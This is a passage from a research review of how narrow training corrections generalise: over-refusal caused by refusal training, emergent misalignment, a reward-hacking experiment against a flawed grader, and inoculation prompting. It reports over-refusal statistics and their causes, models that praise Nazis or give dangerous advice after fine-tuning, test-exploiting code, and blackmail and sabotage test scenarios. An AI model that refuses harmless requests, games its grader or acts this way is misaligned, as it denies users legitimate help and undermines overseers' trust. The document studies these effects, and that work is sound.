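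Preference training also pushes the model away from rejected responses, which can make responses that nobody corrected less likely too. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and one large training step pushes down only the 1% response. The probabilities become about 65%, 34% and 0.2%, so the middle response becomes less likely and the top response more likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why long training with DPO can make even the chosen responses less likely. If a model's most likely response is a stock refusal, penalties for rare harmful answers could make that refusal more likely in the same way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from new responses it generates throughout training.

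### Evidence that refusal spreads by similarity

Lu and colleagues tracked how likely models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were to refuse three requests while being trained to refuse. One asked about terminating people the user disliked, one about eliminating jobs at the user's company, and one about how hurricanes form. The probabilities of refusing the harmful request and the question about jobs rose and fell together. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even the hurricane question.

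The researchers then estimated K in the smallest model, using 25 requests of each kind. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes inside the model was high from the start and stayed roughly constant as training taught the model to refuse.

If similarity drives the spread, refusals should become rarer as requests become less similar to those in the training set. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They call the harmless parts of a harmful training request "refusal triggers". For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs those phrases with a refusal too.

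Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless versions to resemble the originals less and less, ending with general requests such as how to obtain documents safely from an office.

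They fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which had refused at most 4% of these harmless requests before the training. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples, it refused 71% of the harmless versions, 64% of those with a detail removed and 45% of the most general ones. Llama 2, trained with a slightly different method, showed a similar decline, from 67% to 32%. The most general versions were also vaguer and shorter, so distance from the training requests may not explain the whole decline. When the researchers trained the uncensored model only on refusals, it refused 96% of even the most general versions.

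They found the same pattern in Llama 2's internal activations. Among ordinary user questions from a collection called Koala, the ones the model refused produced activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the ones it answered did.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why the effects of many refusals add up. For each training example, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions held 78% of the total squared size of the gradients from 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, so the individual corrections mostly pushed the same way.

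Some of this agreement comes from the wording of the refusals, which hardly varies. When Chen and colleagues paired ordinary requests with the same refusals, the top ten directions held 57%, compared with 29% when the same requests had helpful answers. Harmful requests therefore add agreement beyond what repeated wording produces.

To see how these shared directions affect a look-alike, Chen and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of a refusal and a helpful answer to it. A training step on harmful requests changes the difference between them, log π(refusal) − log π(answer), by about

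η (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful requests, g_refuse is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the look-alike, and the remaining gradient would teach it to answer. If ḡ is more similar to g_refuse, the step makes refusing more likely relative to answering. In three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the shared directions pushed 70% to 84% of look-alikes toward refusal strongly enough to outweigh any opposing push from all other directions.

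The models did distinguish the two kinds of request to some extent. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Much of the distinction faded before the model produced its answer. The classifier ranked a harmful request above a look-alike 86% of the time at layer 13 of 32, but only 68% of the time at layer 29. Guessing would give 50%.

### Lowering the similarity before training

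Lu and colleagues propose making look-alikes and harmful requests less similar to the model before the corrections begin. Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), compares the activations that 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests produce at a middle layer. The loss falls when two requests of the same kind produce similar activations and when a look-alike and a harmful request produce different ones. This stage doesn't teach the model to refuse, so ordinary refusal training follows.

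DCR substantially lowered K between harmful requests and look-alikes. After refusal training, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with DCR and 59% without it. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 71% with DCR and 34% without it. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only two percentage points in Llama-3-8B and one in Qwen2.5-7B.

Lu and colleagues also added the look-alikes from XSTest, with helpful answers, to the refusal training. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance to 53% and left Llama-3-8B's at 59%. The worked example suggests that having too few look-alikes may explain the modest result. The mixture had 250 look-alikes and 1,000 refusals, or one look-alike for every four corrections, while cancelling the spread at a similarity of 0.8 takes four for every five.

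DCR adds less than a minute to about 20 minutes of refusal training, but it can damage other abilities. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred its responses to those of the version without DCR only 46% of the time. Longer contrastive training can also lower the judge's preference rate, which dropped in the smallest model from 52% after three passes through the data to 44% after five.

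### Matched contrast examples

Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama-3-8B on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples. The model refused almost all of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 57% of the Koala questions. When they replaced the ordinary examples with 248 of their harmless versions of the training requests, the refusal rates fell to 59% and 21%, so a few closely matched contrast examples prevented far more refusals than many unrelated ones.

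Over-refusal still remained well above its level before refusal training, when the model had refused 17% of the OR-Bench prompts and 5% of the Koala questions. (One sentence of the paper puts the new rates below that starting level, but its own results contradict this.)

The model also became less safe. It failed to refuse 8% of the harmful prompts in a test called SorryBench when trained with contrast examples, up from 1.4% with ordinary examples. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, this share rose from 8% to 25%. We would expect this loss if the effect of contrast examples spreads to harmful requests, just as the effect of corrections spreads to similar-looking ones.

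How closely the examples match also matters. When Xue and colleagues used the most general rewrites as contrast examples, the model refused 60% of the Koala questions instead of 21%, but it also refused all but 4% of the SorryBench prompts.

### Removing the shared directions

Chen and colleagues try to keep the benefit of contrast examples without making the model less safe. Their method, GOAL (gradient orthogonalization with contrastive learning), removes the part of each contrast example's gradient that lies along the ten shared refusal directions and leaves the gradients of the corrections unchanged. It also includes a loss term, like the one in DCR, that pushes the activations of harmful requests and look-alikes apart.

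In the invented three-parameter model, removing the direction of the harmful request from a contrast example would eliminate the example's push on that request and keep 36% of its push on the Python question. With 200 corrections and 250 contrast examples modified this way, the model would refuse the harmful request 36% of the time and the Python question 4% of the time. Without the removal, the same result would take 400 corrections instead of 200.

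Chen and colleagues instead justify the method by arguing that a real model's helpful answer is a long text, and that learning it can itself push the parameters along the refusal directions. Removing that push should make the model less likely to refuse the look-alike. The condition this requires held for about 70% to 76% of the look-alikes they tested.

Their training set contained 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse, answered 26% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning on the 500 examples raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. With either method, 96% of the responses to a set of harmful prompts were safe. Most of the improvement therefore came from including contrast examples in the training set, and GOAL added less. DCR, which they retrained on a similar selection of look-alikes,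 reached 73%, although its designers intended it for models that had not yet been trained to refuse.

To check that the choice of directions mattered, Chen and colleagues left out the contrastive loss and removed ten random directions instead of the refusal directions. Compliance fell to 60%, lower than with plain fine-tuning, whereas removing the refusal directions gave 72%. They also tried halving the weight of the refusals in training, which raised compliance slightly, to 69%, but reduced the share of safe responses from 96% to 86%.

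Human raters found the additional answers useful. They judged 76% of GOAL's responses to 200 look-alikes both helpful and correct, compared with 66.5% after plain fine-tuning.

The first run of GOAL took 23% longer than plain fine-tuning, but later runs on the same model and data can reuse most of the extra work. The benefit was small on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that already answered 84% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Plain fine-tuning and GOAL both raised that figure to about 86%, and GOAL beat plain fine-tuning by 1 to 2.5 points on four other sets of look-alikes.

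### Feedback about style: RLVF and C3PO

Corrections unrelated to safety also spread. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied one-sentence feedback from users, such as an instruction not to use emojis in emails to the boss. They found that with the methods then in use, the better a model followed the feedback on requests it applied to, the more the model's behaviour changed on other requests.

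The learning-dynamics formula predicts that one-sided corrections spread to similar requests. In the worked example, the log-odds for the look-alike always move 0.8 times as far as those for the harmful request, so a stronger correction also moves the look-alike's log-odds further.

Stephan and colleagues' remedy, C3PO (contextualized critiques with constrained preference optimization), turns one sentence of feedback into a three-part training set. In the table's examples, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code only.

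| Part | Example request | Where the request comes from | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python | GPT-4 | To prefer a revised answer that follows the feedback to its original answer |
| Near-scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | GPT-4 | To keep giving its original answer |
| Out-of-scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | An existing collection of instructions | To keep giving its original answer |

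The near-scope requests serve as contrast examples. The loss combines the three parts:

loss = DPO loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × fine-tuning loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × fine-tuning loss (near-scope)

λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly training protects the old answers. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this protection applies only to requests outside the scope of the feedback, so the model can change a lot on coding questions and hardly at all elsewhere. The model produces the protected answers before training begins, so nobody has to write them, but the method assumes that they were good.

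C3PO followed the feedback about as well as a model given the feedback in its prompt, and it reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. It did this by expanding a single piece of feedback into many examples, most of which showed the model where its behaviour should stay the same. If a large amount of feedback caused overcorrection regardless of its content, this expansion should have made overcorrection worse.

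### Problems for the similarity view

The measurements of K are rough. Lu and colleagues estimated it only for the first token of the response and only from the tokens with the highest scores, using a subset of the model's parameters. They also reduced it to a single number that cannot be negative, so a high value shows that training on one request would strongly affect another, but not whether it would make a refusal more or less likely. Chen and colleagues' calculation keeps the direction of the effect, so it is better evidence.

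Lu and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that look-alikes were more similar to ordinary requests than ordinary requests were to one another. Taken at face value, this suggests that the ordinary examples in the training mixture should have protected the look-alikes better than they did. The formula offers a partial explanation, since a model that already answers ordinary requests gets only a weak push from training on them.

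Lu and colleagues' proof that separating the activations must lower K contains an error. It relies on the product of two vectors' lengths being at most their inner product, when in fact it is always at least as large. The support for the method therefore comes from their measurements before and after DCR. These are fairly strong evidence because the researchers changed the similarity and saw over-refusal fall, although the contrastive stage may also have changed other things in the model.

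The formula's predictions for individual requests are only moderately accurate. Chen and colleagues used it to predict how much one training step would change the preference for refusing each look-alike, and then took the step. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.24 to 0.37 across the three models. Because the formula misses much of the variation in a single step, researchers cannot use it to predict with much confidence which look-alikes a model will refuse after hundreds of steps.

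Similarity between requests may not be the only explanation. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute false refusals to the repetitive wording of refusals. They found that the false refusal rate rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety examples in the training data rose from zero to 40%. Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that repeated wording and harmful content both contribute.

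Refusals sometimes spread to requests that have little in common with asking for help with a crime. In Xue and colleagues' experiment with 22,000 ordinary examples, the uncensored Llama-3-8B refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. The effect depended on the model and the training method, since Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% of the same problems and Llama-3-8B refused none after reinforcement learning. To explain these results by similarity, one would have to show that the problems were close to harmful requests inside the first model but not in the other two cases.

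Most of these measurements come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Lu et al. and Chen et al. both call for tests on larger ones. A larger model might separate look-alikes from harmful requests more accurately, and the same corrections would then spread less.

Contrast examples are hard to use in practice because someone has to foresee where a correction might go wrong. They need not foresee every request, because the benefits of contrast examples also spread to similar requests. Plain fine-tuning with 100 look-alikes raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance from 76% to 92% on OKTest, a set of look-alikes from a source Chen and colleagues had not used in training. But OKTest contains the same general kind of request as the training look-alikes. A developer who expected only that kind of over-refusal would have had no reason to include school mathematics. C3PO likewise depends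 on GPT-4 to work out where a piece of feedback stops applying.

Stephan and colleagues also saw models apply feedback too widely when it was given only in the prompt. A prompt changes no parameters, so the learning-dynamics formula cannot explain that result, which came from how the models interpreted the instruction.

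## The case that models infer a general trait from narrow corrections

According to the inference view, a correction shows a model how to respond to one request and also what kind of assistant would respond that way. If training makes the model behave like that kind of assistant in general, its answers can change even on requests that share no wording with the training examples.

Anthropic relies on this view in training its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, states that training on even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the user. Claude might learn from such a rule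 that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and that trait could do harm in many other conversations.

Askell and colleagues therefore prefer to train good judgement and to give reasons for the rules they keep. They still favour firm rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. Anthropic also acknowledges that rules make a model's actions easier to predict and test.

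The professional-help example is a warning, not an experiment, but a calculation shows how a few examples could have this effect. Suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of two characters, an attentive assistant with a weight of 99% and a self-protective one with a weight of 1%. When a referral would not help the user, the attentive assistant gives one 10% of the time and the self-protective one 90% of the time. Each training example of an unhelpful referral is then nine times as likely to come from the self-protective character, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of that character by nine. Three examples raise its weight from 1% to about 88% (odds of 1:99 to 729:99).

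If the users in those three conversations had asked for a referral, both characters would have given one, and the odds would have stayed at 1:99. The same responses can therefore teach different things depending on the apparent reason for them. Fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly, so this is only an analogy.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a test of whether including reasons for good behavior in training data reduces misconduct. The researchers used fictional scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct such as blackmail or sabotage. Training on similar scenarios in which Claude behaved well reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the same responses to include Claude's deliberation about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They matched that result with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice.

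The rewritten responses were longer and also gave reasons, and the test measured misconduct, not excessive caution. Si and colleagues' refusal experiment bears more directly on overcorrection because it tested models on XSTest's safe questions, and the model trained with a rationale before each refusal answered far more of them.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the habit concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but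 contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature mentions increased under that prompt, they also increased without it by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point.

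The company also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

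A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If an output with one of these mentions enters the data without the Nerdy prompt, training directly teaches the habit outside its original setting, and the model doesn't need to infer a general trait. OpenAI did not measure how much of the habit's spread came from reusing outputs as training data.

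In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblin mentions.

The proportional rise shows that the habit spread, but not that the model had inferred a trait. If the habit grows by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, its log-probability changes by the same amount in both cases. The learning-dynamics formula predicts this if the model processes the two kinds of request very similarly.

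Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the same kind of spread in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. Repeating this for three other behaviours, including sycophancy, and for 15 training prompts gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's activations from those produced with no system prompt, which they treat as the model's default persona.

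The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of responses under that prompt and 51% under the others. When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to its original ones, the rates became 64% and 6%. Like C3PO's protection, this penalty applies only outside the intended scope.

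The results fit a shared default persona and the similarity view equally well, because the experiment measured how close personas are by how close their activations are.

### Emergent misalignment

Better evidence for the inference view comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each response contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

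In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no broad misalignment. An innocent reason for a response seemed to change what the model learned from it, as in the calculation about referrals. Dubiński and colleagues later qualified this result when they found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version did misbehave if test questions contained cues from the training requests.

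*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For every subject, fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

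Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward conveys far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models trained this way adopted a role such as a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

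The researchers also looked for this representation directly, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler components. They found one component associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found components with similar effects in four open models. Strengthening a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely linked to these components included many stories about villains.

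The inferred character is not always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad example. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

How often misalignment appears also depends heavily on the test. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), four models trained on insecure code answered 2,000 prompts from ordinary users, and a judge model rated their responses 28 out of 100 for evil on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the rates usually reported depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the scoring threshold. It also reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different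 ways.

### Why models learn the general behaviour

A model could fit the insecure-code examples by becoming bad only at code or by becoming bad in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is easier to reach, as judged by its efficiency and stability.

A model with two parameters illustrates the efficiency argument. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer rise by 3g + c on coding requests and by 3g on all others, where g represents bad behaviour in general and c represents bad code. To raise the log-odds by 6 on coding requests alone, training would have to raise c by 6 and leave g unchanged. But g has three times the effect of c on coding requests, so ordinary gradient descent on the coding examples raises g by 1.8 and c by 0.6. This smaller change also adds 6 on coding requests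 (3 × 1.8 + 0.6), but it adds 5.4 on all other requests.

The learning-dynamics formula gives the same result. The two kinds of request have a relative similarity of 0.9 because g affects both. A general trait can therefore make two requests similar inside the model even when they share no words. To that extent, the inference and similarity views describe the same process.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule when training on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried gave much better behaviour elsewhere for the same or lower training loss.

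Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reached a similar conclusion with more models and settings. They trained five models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter users, in one subject and then measured the same fault in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the fault spreads as the model learns it. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by also weakening the fault in the training subject. For flattery the two rates were about equal, so a model trained to flatter users with legal questions flattered users with financial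 questions about as often.

The choice of which layers to train had more effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The choice of layers made no difference to flattery.

### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns a general trait because its training examples seem to reveal one, giving it another explanation for those examples should limit how far the behaviour generalises. Inoculation prompting tests this prediction. Researchers leave the training responses unchanged but add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that prompt when they test the model.

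Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals.

They then tried three training sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploited flawed grading, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A matching set of popular tastes caused no misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. When tested without that prompt, the models still showed the narrow habits they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

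Whether a system prompt reduced misalignment depended on its content. One prompt that worked described the model's code as often having subtle errors. A placebo prompt with similar wording mentioned only that users often asked for code, and it did not reduce misalignment.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training responses less surprising, so less general change to the model is needed. In the learning-dynamics formula, this would be a smaller G, the gap between what the model already does and the target. The similarity view can therefore explain much of the effect, but it is harder to use it to explain why a prompt about malice works on examples about musical taste, unless the model already associates odd tastes with bad characters.

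In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief. Inoculating against brevity removed almost all of it while keeping almost all the playfulness.

Inoculation has worked less well in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error. The model had never exploited the flaw before training. The table shows how often it did afterwards, averaged over several training runs.

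| System prompt during the test | Ordinary training | Inoculation prompt | KL penalty on default answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Explicit ban on exploiting tests | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

The inoculation results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, and the method lost most of the gain in correct solutions that ordinary training had produced. One possible reason is that the prompt elicited the fault too weakly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the unwanted behaviour from an untrained model, and cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts work better when they elicit it more strongly.

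Inoculation can also hide a fault. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved under system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some that meant the opposite.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When they used a system prompt to request answers inside a Python template, the rate rose to 25%.

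In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions about making money or being bored. When the same questions mentioned the maritime industry or a fishing trip, 4.3% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, respectively. Similarity to the bad recipes explains why these versions were affected, but it less easily explains why training on poisonous recipes led to bad answers about money. An inferred general trait helps explain that.

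Li and colleagues make the fullest case for similarity. For twelve combinations of model and training set, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the trained model's response, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern (−0.08 on average), so fine-tuning had not simply made the models act as an evil character on every prompt.

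They also rewrote training sets without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. A model that had learned only "this assistant gives harmful advice" should have been less sensitive to format.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the variation, and reported the layer that gave the best result. In three of their four training sets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to misbehave. The format experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the similarity directly.

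### Evidence from corrections

Most of these experiments taught models faults. The goblin reward encouraged a quirk by accident, and the misalignment experiments used bad answers on purpose. A correction usually shows good behaviour in the cases it covers, so these results don't establish that training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it cautious in general. None of the experiments varied the frequency of feedback while holding its content and amount constant. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of the training set and the length of training, which changes how many examples a model sees and how often it sees each one.

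*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines a case of real corrections. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, includes about 11,000 examples that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of them correct a false claim about an invention, as when a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar mistake when a user asked whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said no, then gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13.

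These corrections were a tiny part of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples, so even rare corrections can affect answers they weren't meant to change. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of them, or added questions about true inventions with correct answers, the models rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The dependence on question format and the benefit of contrast examples both favour the similarity view. But leaving out the whole collection of pushback examples also made models less likely to reject true claims about inventions, so corrections on other subjects seem to have made the model more likely to disagree in general.

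## The case that more detailed feedback prevents overcorrection

According to the coarseness view, corrections change more than they should because a single score for a whole answer gives too little information about what was wrong. If so, feedback on each sentence, phrase or token should make the change narrower. The movement experiments varied the share of attempts that got feedback, whereas this view is about how many parts of each attempt get it.

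*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a critique. They range from training on the full written critique to preference training, which reduces the critique to a single number.

Compressing feedback into one score per answer can make training discourage sound sentences and leave faulty ones uncorrected. Suppose a model writes answers of ten sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of containing an error, and a reviewer subtracts one point per error. The average score is −1. Training makes the sentences of an answer more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. With one score per answer, a sound sentence becomes less likely whenever the other nine contain two or more errors, which happens 23% of the time. A faulty sentence in an otherwise sound answer becomes neither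 more nor less likely, because that answer's score is exactly average. With one score per sentence, training makes every sound sentence more likely and every faulty one less likely.

On average, though, both kinds of feedback push a sound sentence up by 0.1 and a faulty one down by 0.9. Coarse feedback is noisier, but the noise averages out with enough examples. The exception is when a harmless feature always accompanies the error. If every dangerous answer opens with a cheerful greeting, scoring whole answers will discourage cheerful greetings no matter how many answers the reviewer scores. Scoring the greeting separately would prevent this.

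However, a model trained to refuse "How do I kill a person?" can also refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" because it processes the two questions similarly. Scoring every sentence of its answer to the first question does not show the model that it should answer the second. The claim that more detailed feedback prevents overcorrection is therefore more plausible for faults in part of an answer, such as a false sentence, than for refusals.

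### Scores for sentences and phrases

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned detailed human feedback into rewards. People read a model's answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false sentences and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. One scores each part of a sentence, another each sentence, and the third the whole answer. The reward at token t is

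reward = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log( π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ) )

Here Rₖ is the score from reward model k, and wₖ is its weight. The score counts only at the last token of each segment the model judges. The last term is the KL penalty. Marking faults took people about six minutes per question, the same as ranking whole answers.

Their cleanest test of more detailed feedback used a different task, in which GPT-2 continued texts that tend to provoke toxic language. An automatic scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 1. One model received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of its whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the two models' training differed only in how precisely the reward located the toxicity.

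The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per continuation, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also did less damage to fluency. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text less predictable, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with one reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. All of these measurements come from prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. Wu and colleagues did not check whether either model became evasive on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, so their experiment does not show whether more detailed feedback prevents overcorrection.

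In the question-answering task, training on rankings of whole answers reduced false statements but made irrelevance and repetition more common than before training. Training on the three detailed scores reduced false statements further without that side effect. Human judges preferred the answers from detailed feedback 30.5% of the time and those from rankings 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The two kinds of feedback also differed in content, since the rankings didn't identify specific faults.

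Detailed feedback can itself cause overcorrection when one of the three reward models is removed. Without the relevance scorer, answers became about three-quarters longer as the model copied long stretches from its source passages, and the share of relevant phrases fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factual scorer, answers became more relevant but less accurate than before reinforcement learning. The remaining scores were just as detailed, but none counteracted the push toward longer or more direct answers.

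### Learning from edited answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) uses feedback on highlighted phrases to produce better answers rather than rewards. People marked the phrases they liked and disliked in 277 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, from left to right. Each two consecutive versions formed a preference pair, with the later version as the chosen response.

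Preference pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other should keep the change to the model narrow. In the DPO loss, the text before the edit cancels exactly because it is the same in both responses. The text after the edit cancels only partly, because the model assigns it different probabilities once the earlier words have changed.

The table shows how human judges rated models trained on different kinds of pairs. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and a lead of 169 points corresponds to winning about 73% of them.

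| Training pairs | Number | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its fully edited version | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive edits, a subset | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

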